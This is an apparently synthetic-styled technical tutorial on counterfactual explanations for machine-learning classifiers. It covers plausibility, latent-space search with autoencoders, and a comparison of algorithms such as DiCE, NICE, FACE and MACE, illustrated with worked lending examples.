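# Counterfactual explanations for classifiers: searching latent spaces for close and realistic changes

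## What a counterfactual explanation says and what is needed to compute one

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to differ for a classifier to reach a different decision about it. The usual example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). A lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the same person would have received an offer with an income of £45,000. This gives the applicant a fact about their own file and deliberately leaves out the inside of the lender's model. Even a small neural network that Wachter and colleagues trained for a demonstration, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, had 941 weights, and few laypeople could reason from a list of those.

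In their general definition, the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and if those variables had taken other values, "and all other variables had remained constant", it would have returned score p′. Any variable the explanation doesn't mention therefore stays fixed, so the applicant on £45,000 has the same job, debts and address as the applicant on £30,000. This makes the claim easy to check, since anyone with access to the model can enter the altered file and read the score. It also causes a good deal of trouble, because in real life income seldom changes without other variables changing too.

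### A lender with two features

A classifier is a function that takes an input, here a row of facts about an applicant, and assigns it to a class, here "accept" or "refuse". Most classifiers first compute a number, the score, and compare it with a threshold. Suppose an invented lender looks only at annual income, in thousands of pounds, and at how many loans the applicant already has:

score = 0.1 × income − 0.5 × loans − 3.5

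The lender accepts if the score is zero or higher. The query, written x0, is the input whose classification needs explaining. Here x0 = (30, 2), an applicant with an income of £30,000 and two loans. The score is 3 − 1 − 3.5 = −1.5, so the lender refuses. The target class is the decision that the counterfactual should obtain, in this case "accept". Raising the income to 45 brings the score to exactly zero, so the sentence about £45,000 is true of this lender.

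Other such sentences are also true. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, here a straight line through (45, 2), (40, 1) and (35, 0), and any point on or beyond it is a counterfactual for this applicant. A neural network's boundary is a curved surface that nobody can write down, so a search has to find it in steps. The search usually follows the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each feature changes. For the invented lender the gradient is (0.1, −0.5) everywhere, so another £1,000 adds 0.1 to the score and another loan takes away 0.5. A neural network's gradient differs from point to point, and software computes it by the same procedure as in training. A decision tree has no useful gradient because its output changes in jumps, so a search can instead try inputs and observe the decisions, or work from the tree's rules.

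### What makes one counterfactual better than another

A counterfactual must at least be valid, meaning that the classifier puts it in the target class. Reaching £44,000 and keeping both loans would not be a valid counterfactual for the applicant, because the score would be −0.1 and the lender would still refuse. A method's flip rate is the share of queries for which it produces a valid counterfactual.

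Closeness, or proximity, is how little the counterfactual differs from the query under a stated distance, and the choice of distance can change which counterfactual is closest. If one loan counts for as much as £1,000 of income, then (35, 0) lies at distance 5 + 2 = 7 from the query and (45, 2) lies at distance 15, so paying off the loans is the nearer option. If one loan counts for as much as £10,000, the distances become 25 and 15 and the order reverses. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that the training data alone cannot settle these relative weights. Someone has to choose them, and the choice determines which explanation the applicant receives.

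A sparse counterfactual changes few features. The applicant at (45, 2) differs from the query in one feature and the applicant at (35, 0) in two, so the closest counterfactual under the first distance is not the sparsest. Wachter and colleagues wanted sparse counterfactuals because people can understand them more easily. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) observe in *A survey of algorithmic recourse* that this preference is common but not universal.

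A counterfactual can be valid, close and sparse but still unrealistic. Its plausibility is how likely it is under the distribution of real data, usually the data of the target class. Suppose the lender's file also includes take-home pay. A counterfactual that raises salary from £30,000 to £45,000 but leaves take-home pay at £24,000 is implausible, because tax would not reduce a £45,000 salary that far. Karimi and colleagues find three versions of the plausibility requirement in the literature. The weakest requires only that each feature stay within its permitted range, which this example satisfies. A stricter version requires the whole combination of features to fall where real records are common. The third requires the counterfactual to be an actual record from the dataset or to lie near a typical one.

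Faithfulness is how well a counterfactual reflects what the classifier has learned, rather than what the data look like. If a lender's model gives great weight to existing loans, a faithful counterfactual shows this, even when an explanation about income would sound more natural.

A plausible counterfactual is not always faithful to the classifier. For example, a second lender's classifier might have learned to decide on postcode alone. A program that generates realistic accepted applicants gives a refused applicant a profile with a better postcode, £12,000 more income, four more years in the job and no other loans. The profile is valid because the classifier accepts it, and plausible because such a person could well exist. But only the postcode affected the decision, and the applicant is left believing that the lender cares about income. A counterfactual that changes only the postcode might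 show a rent of £400 a month in a district where nobody pays less than £1,500. This profile is implausible because hardly any real applicant looks like it, but it is faithful because it changes only what the classifier responds to.

### Auditing a model, contesting a decision, changing the outcome

Which of those two profiles is better depends on who is asking. Wachter and colleagues distinguish three purposes: understanding why a decision was made, contesting it, and learning what could change the result next time.

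A counterfactual used to understand or audit a model may change any feature, including those that no one can change in real life. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network on law-school records to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. For each of five students, they then looked for changes that would bring the predicted grade to the average. The counterfactuals for the three white students changed only the exam score. Those for the two Black students also changed race to white, which shows that the network's predictions for those two depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it reveals only some of the facts on which the decision depends. Wachter and colleagues think that large-scale statistics are better for finding systematic bias.

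A counterfactual such as "be white" is useless as advice. Recourse is a change that a person could make to get a better decision, so it limits which features a counterfactual may change. Karimi and colleagues sort features into those a person can act on (a bank balance), those that change only as a result of something else (a credit score, which improves after regular repayments) and those that are immutable (a birthplace). A plausible counterfactual can still change an immutable feature. In their example, the United States denies a visa to a Middle Eastern PhD student who wants to attend a conference. Students from other countries with the same academic record get visas, so a counterfactual with another birthplace is realistic, but the student cannot act on it.

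A counterfactual can also help someone contest a decision that was based on wrong data. If the lender has recorded the wrong income, the £45,000 counterfactual shows the applicant which entry to check. This leaves much less to search through when a company holds tens of thousands of items about a person. If the recorded income is right, the counterfactual gives no grounds for complaint about the data, though it may still be useful advice.

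A counterfactual explanation may also leave out the factor that counted most against the applicant. Barocas and colleagues compare counterfactuals with the notices that US credit law requires after a refusal, which list the principal reasons for it, in practice no more than four. One official method for choosing those reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average of other applicants. A counterfactual search instead looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. An applicant with a bankruptcy on file might learn that another $5,000 of income would have been enough, but not how heavily the bankruptcy counted. That may be the right answer for someone who wants the loan next year, but it is a poor justification of the refusal.

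### A claim about the model, not about the world

Wachter and colleagues derive their definition from a philosophical account of belief, and they state explicitly that a counterfactual describes only what the model "believes". Their example is someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. That someone can truthfully say "If you were not a Capricorn, I would trust you less", even if star signs have no bearing on trustworthiness. Similarly, a counterfactual can correctly state the income at which a classifier would accept an applicant, but this does not imply that earning more makes anyone repay loans, or that an applicant who sets out to earn more will end up with the file the counterfactual describes.

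This last gap is the most serious for recourse. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who is told to earn more and moves to a better-paid job resets their length of employment to zero, and may be refused again even after reaching the income in the explanation. An applicant who stays in the same job and waits for a raise increases both features, so a smaller raise than the explanation named is enough. Because the explanation held all other variables constant, the income it named was too low for the first applicant and too high for the second.

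Karimi and colleagues turn the difference into two separate optimisation problems. Write h for the classifier's decision. An explanation solves

minimise distance(x, x0) over plausible inputs x, subject to h(x) ≠ h(x0)

and answers the question of what profile would have got the loan. A recommendation solves

minimise cost(a) over feasible actions a, subject to h(x after a) ≠ h(x0)

where "x after a" is the profile that results once the action has worked its way through a causal model of the applicant's circumstances. This answers the question of what the person could do to acquire such a profile. Cost and distance are different things: two bank balances $500 apart are equally far from each other in both directions, but spending $500 is easier than saving it.

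Karimi and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to provide recourse should solve the second problem. They also report that the great majority of the more than fifty papers they surveyed solve the first, because the second needs causal knowledge that observational data alone cannot supply. Wachter and colleagues had defended leaving causality out. They argued that a person checking a file for mistakes can reasonably treat the mistakes as independent of one another, and that a company would find it very hard to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public. Their defence seems right for auditing and for finding errors in a file, but it does not justify using a bare counterfactual as advice. Advice also requires the lender to keep the same model until the applicant comes back.

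### The legal motive

Wachter and colleagues made their 2017 proposal partly for legal reasons. They argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains no binding right to an explanation of individual decisions, and offered counterfactuals as something companies could provide anyway without exposing their models. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has since recognised a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, as quoted in Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 129* (2025). The case, C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, concerned a mobile operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far different data would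 have changed the result, and that handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court therefore accepts counterfactual information as one form of explanation but does not require it. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) adds that for black-box models such explanations may be expensive to produce and still only approximate.

Faithfulness was also an issue in the case. In the opinion to the Court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) recounts that the firm gave the customer information showing a particularly high credit rating. But the refusal was based on a profile that classed her as unable to afford even the €10.

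### Describing what real inputs look like

Computing a counterfactual requires access to the classifier and a distance measure. Computing a plausible one also requires some description of real data, which is the hard part. This description is especially important for images, because the smallest change that flips an image classifier is typically an adversarial example, an alteration that people can barely see and that changes nothing meaningful in the picture. Wachter and colleagues noticed that finding an adversarial example is mathematically the same task as finding the closest counterfactual. Their informal explanation was that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that coming from a possible world matters at least as much as being close, and that counterfactuals for images would not be reliable until researchers could characterise the space of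 real images.

Such a space is usually called the data manifold, the lower-dimensional region of input space near which real data lie. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static. Handwritten digits occupy a thin region because a few factors (which digit it is, its slant, the thickness of the pen) determine most of the pixels. Similarly, if take-home pay in credit files is always about 80 per cent of salary, real applicants lie along a line in the plane of those two features, and one number is enough to locate a person on it.

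An autoencoder learns such a description from examples. Its encoder E compresses an input x to a short code z = E(x), and its decoder D rebuilds an input from the code. Training adjusts both to make the average of ‖x − D(E(x))‖² small over the training data. Since the code is shorter than the input, the autoencoder cannot simply copy the input, and it can reconstruct inputs accurately only by using regularities in the data. The space of possible codes is the latent space.

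For the two pay features, in thousands of pounds, the decoder D(z) = (z, 0.8z) traces the line of real applicants, and the best encoder E maps each input to the code of the nearest point on that line. The query (30, 24) has the code 30, which decodes to the same point. The implausible applicant with a salary of 45 and take-home pay of 24 has the code 39.1, which decodes to (39.1, 31.3). The reconstruction error, x − D(E(x)), is zero for the first applicant and has a length of about 9.4 for the second. This length roughly measures how far an input is from the manifold.

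An ordinary autoencoder has no reason to arrange its codes tidily. They can form scattered clumps, and a code from the gap between two clumps may decode to nonsense. The variational autoencoder (VAE) adds a constraint against this. Its encoder returns a small cloud for each input instead of a single code: a normal distribution q(z|x) with mean μ and standard deviation σ in each latent dimension. The decoder then works from a random draw out of that cloud. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

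loss(x) = average over z drawn from q(z|x) of [−log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I))

The first is the reconstruction term, which is large when the decoder gives the original input a low probability. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the cloud is from the prior, a fixed, simple distribution that is usually a standard normal. In a single latent dimension it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is 0 for a cloud with μ = 0 and σ = 1 and about 2.3 for one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. Penalizing this divergence keeps codes near the origin and makes their clouds overlap, which leaves fewer gaps. A code drawn from the prior usually decodes to something that resembles the data.

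The second term can make the code lose detail. A cloud that matched the prior exactly would carry no information about its input, so training favors keeping a detail only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it increases the second term. Common patterns easily meet this condition, but rare ones may not. For example, the decoder can reconstruct an applicant who has a high salary and six open loans as having only two loans.

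## The main families of algorithm and how to choose among them

An autoencoder is one way to bring real data into the search, but several families of algorithm don't use one. They differ in how they find a counterfactual and in how much access to the classifier they need. Some need only its decisions, so they work even when a company offers the model as a remote service. Others need its scores, its gradient or all of its parameters. Many also need real records to compare against.

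### Searching outwards from the query

Gradient search starts at the query and takes small steps to improve an objective until the decision flips. The objective usually combines reaching the target decision with staying close to the query. The method needs a differentiable classifier, such as a neural network, and it can miss the closest counterfactual or find none. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) counts gradient search as one of the two most common types, along with methods that start from neighbouring records.

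Mothilal, Sharma and Tan designed a gradient method called DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) that returns several counterfactuals for one query. According to the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), this lets users choose the ones they find easier to understand. DiCE adds a term to the objective that rewards the counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ for being far from one another. The term is the determinant of a matrix K with entries

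K_ij = 1 / (1 + distance(c_i, c_j))

The reward for separating two counterfactuals by a distance d is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and about 0.94 at a distance of 3. Because the reward levels off, the closeness term can stop the pair from moving further and further from the query.

Without gradients, a search has to rely on the classifier's outputs at the points it tries. In *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017) give the example of a physician who uses a diagnostic tool without knowing its model or the patient data used to train it. Their algorithm, Growing Spheres, needs only the query and the classifier's decisions. It samples random points in a small ball around the query and, if any has a different class, halves the radius until none does. It then samples successive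 shells, moving outwards, until it finds a point with a different class, and keeps the closest such point to the query. Finally, it resets features to their original values, starting with the one that changed least, and stops before a reset would return the point to the query's class.

This last step works well for sparsity. Laugel and colleagues explained a random forest that used 58 features to predict whether a news article would get more than 1,400 shares. For 80 per cent of the 11,893 test articles, the counterfactual changed nine features or fewer. But random sampling cannot guarantee that the counterfactual it finds is the closest one, and Brughmans and colleagues note that the method handles only numerical features. The method also does not check whether its counterfactuals are plausible. When Laugel and colleagues applied it to a classifier of handwritten eights and nines, the results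 were not proper digits, and a person would probably still have read one supposed eight as a noisy nine. They accepted this because they wanted to find out what the classifier responds to, even if the inputs are unrealistic.

Evolutionary search also needs only the classifier's output, and it can optimize several objectives at once. *COUNTARFACTUALS* (Dandl, Blesch and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier evolutionary method that keeps four objectives separate: validity, closeness, distance to the nearest real records and number of changed features. The method generates candidates near the query, then recombines and randomly alters the best of them. It ranks old and new candidates by the four objectives and by how much they differ from one another, keeps the top ones, and repeats until the results stop improving.

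The output is a Pareto set, which leaves out any candidate that another candidate matches or beats on every objective and beats on at least one. For the invented lender, if one loan counts as much as £1,000 of income, (35, 0) is closer to the query and (45, 2) changes fewer features, so both stay. The candidate (45, 1) changes two features and is further away than either, so it is excluded.

The set may still miss better candidates. The plausibility measure also uses the distance to only one real record by default, so a counterfactual can score well by lying next to an isolated record.

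### Exact solvers and their cost

An exact solver can prove that no smaller change would have worked, because it uses a mathematical description of the classifier itself. For a linear classifier, this description can be an integer program, which minimises a quantity under linear constraints and requires some variables to be whole numbers. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) presents a toolkit based on this principle. According to *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019), the toolkit generates advice for individuals and measures how difficult recourse is across a population.

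For the invented lender, the main constraint is 0.1 × income − 0.5 × loans ≥ 3.5. The solver would return (35, 0) and prove that no nearer applicant gets the loan. If the applicant could not earn more than £34,000, the score would be at most −0.1 even with no loans, and the solver would prove that no counterfactual exists. A random search that found nothing would not show whether one exists. Russell extended the approach to mixed data types and generated several answers by adding constraints that rule out the changes already proposed.

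MACE, from *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019), also handles nonlinear classifiers. It translates the classifier, the distance and any plausibility constraints into logical formulas, then uses a standard solver to check whether any input within distance δ of the query flips the decision. It lowers δ if such an input exists, raises it otherwise, and checks again. If each check halves the remaining interval, ten checks locate the smallest distance to within a thousandth of the starting range. MACE finds a counterfactual for every query that has one. Karimi and colleagues class it as a white-box method despite its name, because the solver needs the model's parameters.

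Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that finding the closest counterfactual is NP-hard for a classifier written as a logical formula over yes-or-no features, so every known algorithm can take exponentially long in the worst case. Checking that a candidate flips the decision takes time proportional to the number of features, but confirming that it is the closest is intractable in general. Both finding and confirming the closest counterfactual can be much easier for particular types of classifier, such as decision trees. Brughmans and colleagues left MACE out of their comparison partly because its solver made it slow.

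A compromise is to search a finite grid but skip as much of it as possible, since ten possible values for each of eight features already give 100 million combinations. The algorithm in *P2CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) changes one feature at a time. It abandons a line of search when, for example, a solution already found is at least as good on every objective, or the partly changed profile already looks unlike any real record. It checks the profile with an isolation forest, a set of random trees in which unusual records end up alone after only a few splits. When a split depends on a feature that has no value yet, the algorithm follows both branches.

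P²CE also stops searching a branch when it estimates that the score can no longer reach the threshold. It estimates the highest reachable score from SHAP values, which divide a prediction into one contribution per feature. Suppose the current score is 0.32, the threshold is 0.5, and two features can still be changed. They now contribute −0.02 and −0.01, and their highest contributions across a large dataset are 0.07 and 0.05. Replacing the current contributions with the highest ones gives 0.32 + 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.47, so P²CE stops searching this branch. The estimate ignores how one feature's contribution can shift when another feature changes, and most SHAP values are approximations. P²CE can therefore discard a valid answer, and its claim to optimality is weaker than a solver's.

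In exchange, P²CE is fast. On a neural network trained with Taiwanese credit-card data, it took 0.8 seconds per query on average, while its predecessor MAPOCAM, which had no such estimate for neural networks, took 119 seconds. Their trade-offs were nearly equal in quality (0.39 against 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1). An outlier detector flagged 1 per cent of P²CE's results, 11 per cent of MAPOCAM's and 93 per cent of those from a gradient-free version of DiCE. In one example, an income classifier put an unmarried person who worked 30 hours a week in the lower-income class. DiCE twice proposed a working week of 97 hours. P²CE's three suggestions included a more realistic 52 hours, but all three also involved getting married.

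### Real records as endpoints and stepping stones

A search can also make its counterfactuals more plausible by copying values from people who already received the target decision. NICE (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations), by Brughmans and colleagues, first finds the closest training record that the classifier correctly puts in the target class. It then copies this neighbour's values into the query one feature at a time until the decision flips. At each step, it chooses the differing feature with the highest reward. If no earlier copy flips the decision, the last one makes the query identical to the neighbour, so NICE always finds a counterfactual if the training data contain a suitable neighbour.

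NICE needs training records and the classifier's scores, but no gradient. It handles categorical features without conversion because its distance adds 1 for each one that differs. For a numerical feature, it divides the difference by the feature's range.

Suppose the lender's file lists salary and take-home pay, both in thousands of pounds, and number of loans, and the score ignores take-home pay. The query is (30, 24, 2) and the nearest accepted applicant is (46, 36.8, 1). Copying the salary raises the score by 1.6, and copying the number of loans raises it by 0.5. The sparsity version of NICE copies the salary and stops at (46, 24, 2), with a score of 0.1. The result changes only one feature, but by more than necessary. A salary of £45,000 would have been enough, but NICE can only change a feature to the neighbour's value. The result is also implausible, because mixing the values of two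 real applicants has paired a £46,000 salary with take-home pay of £24,000.

Another version of NICE deals with this by multiplying each rise in score by the fall in an autoencoder's reconstruction error. With the decoder D(z) = (z, 0.8z) for the two pay features, changing the salary alone increases the error from 0 to 10, so the reward is negative. NICE then copies the take-home pay before the salary, and the two end up consistent. The autoencoder scores candidates but does not generate them.

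Brughmans and colleagues compared four versions of NICE with six other algorithms on 40 tabular datasets. With a neural network as the classifier, the sparse version took an average of 15 milliseconds per query and the plausibility version took 81. DiCE took more than two minutes and found a counterfactual for only 70 per cent of queries, but it is a gradient method and was at a disadvantage because it ran without gradients. On nearly every measure of plausibility, the simplest version of NICE, which returns the neighbour unchanged, did at least as well as the other versions. Of its counterfactuals for the neural network, 94 per cent also worked for a random forest trained on the same data, compared with 68 per cent for the sparse version. However, its counterfactuals require many changes, and the one an applicant receives is someone else's record.

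Poyiadzi and colleagues object that even a realistic endpoint can be out of reach. A low-skilled mortgage applicant who hears that double the salary would be enough may have to acquire new skills first. Their algorithm, FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations), looks for a route made of real records:

1. Connect every pair of records that lie within a set distance of each other, leaving out impossible transitions such as becoming younger.
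2. Give each connection a cost that rises with its length and with the scarcity of data around its midpoint.
3. Mark the records that the classifier puts in the target class with enough confidence and that lie where data are dense enough.
4. Find the cheapest path from the query to a marked record with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest routes through a network.

In their experiments the cost of connecting two records was

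cost(x_i, x_j) = −log p((x_i + x_j)/2) × ‖x_i − x_j‖

where p is the estimated density. A jump of length 2 across a gap with density 0.01 costs 4.6 × 2 = 9.2. Three steps of length 1 through a region with density 0.5 cost 3 × 0.69 = 2.1, so FACE takes the longer way round. It may end up at a record that is further from the query than another valid one, and Poyiadzi and colleagues consider that the better answer.

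FACE guarantees the shortest weighted path in its graph, but the graph depends on the settings. On a toy dataset, strict settings produced no path and loose ones produced bad counterfactuals. On handwritten digits, the paths led from a zero through other zeros to an eight. Poyiadzi and colleagues left for later work the tests on real-world data that change over time, so these experiments do not show that a person could follow such a path. Each step leads to a different person's record, and the existence of many similar people does not mean that anyone ever moved from one position to the next.

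The graph can also become very large. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that a common implementation needs memory proportional to the square of the number of records. For a dataset of 48,842 people, that is about 2.4 billion entries, and the experiments had to use a sample of the data. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) builds on FACE with a Bayesian network, which models how the features depend on one another. It adds up the negative log-likelihood along each small segment of a path.

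### Computing the consequences of an action

Causal recourse calculates what would happen to the rest of a person's file if they changed one thing. It needs a structural causal model, which has an equation for each feature in terms of its causes plus a remainder that is particular to the individual. Suppose the equation for loans is

loans = 6 − 0.1 × income + u

An average applicant on £30,000 has three loans. The applicant in the query has two, so u = −1. The method keeps this remainder fixed, sets the income to a new value and recomputes the loans. At £40,000 the applicant has one loan and the lender's score is exactly zero, so a raise of £10,000 is enough. The ordinary counterfactual, which holds the loans at two, required a raise of £15,000.

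Researchers have used logic solvers, gradient descent and brute force to find the action that requires the least effort, and these methods need different access to the classifier. Karimi and colleagues point out that such a recommendation also supplies an explanation, because it comes with a profile that would get the loan. But the recommendation depends on the equations being right. If higher earners don't pay off their loans, the applicant who reaches £40,000 still has two loans, scores −0.5 and is refused again.

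### Generators that answer in one pass

A one-pass generator does most of its computation before a query arrives, unlike the methods described so far. Typically, a neural network takes a query and a target class and outputs a counterfactual. Its training penalises outputs that fail to flip the decision or stray too far from the query. Each new query then takes a single run of the network. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma developed a generator of this type with causal constraints. Dandl and colleagues note that it works only for neural-network classifiers and does not aim for sparsity. An individual output can still be invalid, so each one must be checked with the classifier.

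*Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) describes how generative adversarial networks (GANs) can produce counterfactual images. A GAN trains its generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. One variant outputs only the change to add to the query image. GANs can produce very realistic images, but their training is often unstable, and some generators end up producing only a few kinds of output.

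Dandl and colleagues use trees for the same purpose, since they tend to suit tabular data and handle categories directly. Their method, CountARFactuals, trains a random forest to distinguish real records from synthetic ones. It then draws better synthetic records from the leaves of the forest, trains a new forest on those, and repeats this until the forest can no longer distinguish the two. By then the features within each leaf are roughly independent, which makes it easy to estimate how likely a record is and to sample new ones. The method includes the classifier's prediction as a feature, so it can sample records that probably belong to the target class.

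For a given query, the method selects features that strongly affect the prediction, samples values for them and keeps the other features at the query's values. It keeps only the samples that the classifier puts in the target class and returns their Pareto set.

In one example, a classifier rated a batch of coffee beans from Taiwan, grown at 800 metres, as bad. One counterfactual changed only the altitude, to about 950 metres. Another changed the origin to Colombia, the altitude to 1,736 metres and the variety to the one most common in the Colombian records. On synthetic data with a known density, the method produced more plausible counterfactuals than NICE or the earlier evolutionary search, and was the fastest on average. Its density estimate had a median correlation of 0.84 with the true plausibility, compared with 0.69 for distance to the nearest records.

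Latent search also uses a generator, but it runs a new search for every query, adjusting the code z, decoding it and checking the classifier's output. It usually needs gradients, and it doesn't guarantee that the classifier's decision will flip or that the change will be the smallest possible. For images, much of this work now uses diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step.

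### Which properties can hold together

For classifiers whose features have finitely many values, Amgoud and Cooper wrote nine axioms, each stating a property that people want from an explanation. They found seven combinations of these axioms that no method can satisfy for every classifier and query.

One of these combinations requires that every query gets an explanation, that the explanation contains only values the query lacks, and that these values change the decision whatever the other features are. Suppose a lender accepts only people who have a guarantor and no loans, and an applicant has neither a guarantor nor loans. "Have a guarantor" fails because the lender refuses people who have both a guarantor and loans. "Have loans" fails with or without a guarantor, because the lender refuses anyone with loans. "Have no loans" is ruled out because it is already true of the applicant. This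 applicant therefore can't get an explanation that meets the other two requirements.

If an explanation only has to work for this applicant, with everything else unchanged, one always exists, and here it is "have a guarantor". Amgoud and Cooper prove that any method that picks the closest counterfactual under some distance gives this weaker type of explanation, and they find that nearly all existing methods do. Such an explanation may not work for other people. For example, the invented lender accepts an applicant with £45,000 and two loans but refuses one with £45,000 and three.

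Methods also cannot always supply an explanation that names what the applicant should not have been, such as "if your income had not been £30,000". That explanation is true only if every other income would have changed the decision, and the lender would still refuse at £31,000. People may find such explanations appealing because they are short and cover many alternatives at once. No method can always give everyone in a class the same explanation using only values new to each of them, either, because every possible value may already occur somewhere in that class.

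Amgoud and Cooper identify five types of counterfactual across the compatible combinations of axioms, some about a single input and some about a whole class. Closeness, plausibility and diversity are not among the axioms, but they help to choose between counterfactuals of the same type. Whether a close counterfactual can also be plausible depends on how much real data lies near the decision boundary.

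### Choosing a method

| Method | Access to the classifier | Suitable data | Proof that nothing closer exists | Several answers | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, DiCE | Gradient | Tabular or images; categories need encoding | No | Yes, with DiCE | None |
| Growing Spheres | Decisions | Numerical tabular | No | No | None |
| Evolutionary search | Scores | Mixed tabular | No | Yes | None |
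| Integer programs, MACE | All parameters | Mixed tabular | Yes | Yes, with added constraints | Translating the model |
| P²CE | Scores and SHAP values | Tabular | Approximate, on a grid | Yes | Isolation forest, SHAP values |
| NICE | Scores | Mixed tabular | No | One as standard | None, or an autoencoder |
| FACE | Scores | Mainly numerical | Only for paths in its graph | Yes | Building the graph |
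| Causal recourse | Depends on the search | Tabular | Depends on the search | Depends on the search | A causal model |
| One-pass neural generator | Usually gradient, in training | Tabular or images | No | Often, by sampling | Training a generator for each classifier |
| CountARFactuals | Scores | Mixed tabular | No | Yes | Training a forest |
| Latent search | Usually gradient | Images, numerical tabular | No | Yes, from different starts | Training an autoencoder |

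A lender might use an ensemble of boosted trees with 20 features, some of them categorical. The trees have no useful gradient, which rules out DiCE in its original form and most latent search. If the law requires an explanation for every refusal, NICE is a sensible default, because it always finds an answer and took about half a second per query on random forests in the NICE paper's tests. The lender should look for neighbours only among people who share the applicant's immutable features. If it instead blocks changes to those features during the search, NICE may run out of values to copy and can no longer guarantee an answer. For an applicant who wants to compare options, P²CE or CountARFactuals is a better choice. If a regulator wants to know whether a smaller change would have been enough, the lender can run an exact solver on a sample of cases overnight.

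Suppose a hospital has a neural network that classifies chest scans of 512 by 512 pixels. Each scan has 262,144 features. NICE could need about 34 billion calls to the classifier to copy them one by one, and would probably produce a patchwork of two patients. FACE would return another patient's scan. Gradient search on the pixels is fast but tends to produce adversarial examples. The remaining option is a generator, which the hospital can train only if it has enough scans. If it wants to compare several classifiers, latent search can use one autoencoder for all of them, whereas a one-pass generator typically has to be trained separately for each. In either case, the hospital should first check that the generator can reproduce the abnormality in question, because a VAE may leave rare details such as a small tumour out of its code.

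## Setting up the search: changing the decision while staying close to the query

Latent search is a modification of gradient search, and gradient search has a standard objective, which comes from Wachter and colleagues. Given a query x0, a classifier with output f and a target output y′, the search looks for the input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x0, x′)

The first term is small when the classifier's output is near the target. The second is the distance between the candidate and the query, and λ sets how much the target counts relative to the distance. The search is similar to training a neural network, except that it adjusts the input instead of the weights. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser that can train the classifier seems to work for the search too. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

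### How λ steers the search

Suppose a lender uses two credit ratings of each applicant, x1 and x2, from two different agencies. Both are on a scale where 0 is average, and in the data they are nearly always equal. The lender computes

s = 3x1 − x2 − 2

and approves anyone whose score is above 0. A classifier can easily learn a negative weight like this one, because the data contain almost no applicants whose ratings differ. The query is (0, 0), an average applicant, who scores −2 and doesn't get the loan.

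If the target score is 0 and d is the squared Euclidean distance, the minimum has an exact formula:

x′ = 2λ / (1 + 10λ) × (3, −1)

The 2 is the amount by which the query misses the target, and the 10 is 3² + 1², the squared length of the gradient.

| λ | x′ | Score | Distance from the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.30, −0.10) | −1.00 | 0.32 |
| 1 | (0.55, −0.18) | −0.18 | 0.57 |
| 10 | (0.59, −0.20) | −0.02 | 0.63 |
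| 100 | (0.60, −0.20) | −0.002 | 0.63 |

With a small λ, the search stops halfway because moving further would increase the distance term more than it would reduce the weighted prediction loss. As λ grows, the solution approaches (0.6, −0.2), the nearest point on the decision boundary. Wachter and colleagues therefore maximise over λ while minimising over x′. Raising λ makes the objective arbitrarily large for any candidate that misses the target, so the solution is the closest candidate that reaches it.

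Starting with a huge λ would be a mistake for a nonlinear classifier. The distance term would hardly affect the gradient, and the optimiser could settle wherever it first reached the target. The procedure instead raises λ gradually. Lecture slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024) set it out in roughly these steps:

1. Choose a target y′, a tolerance ε and a small λ.
2. Pick a random input as the first candidate.
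3. Minimise the objective from there.
4. While |f(x′) − y′| is greater than ε, raise λ and minimise again, starting from the current candidate.
5. Repeat from other random inputs, then keep the best result or return several.

The restarts matter because a neural network's objective can have many local minima. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering the different minima as alternative explanations. The two-rating lender has a linear score, so every start leads to the same answer.

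That answer is strange because at (0.6, −0.2) one agency rates the applicant well above average and the other rates the same person below average, a combination that doesn't occur in the data. The search lowers x2 because this raises the score, and the objective doesn't account for the two ratings rising and falling together. The move has a length of 0.63, with components of 0.28 along the line of equal ratings and 0.57 perpendicular to it.

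### Loss, target score and stopping rule

Every candidate in the table above still has a negative score. A search that targets the boundary exactly and accepts any score within a tolerance of it can therefore return an invalid counterfactual. The simplest fix is to set the target slightly past the boundary. With a target of 0.05 and λ = 10, the score ends at 0.03 and the lender approves the loan. A higher target gives a safer margin but moves the counterfactual further from the query.

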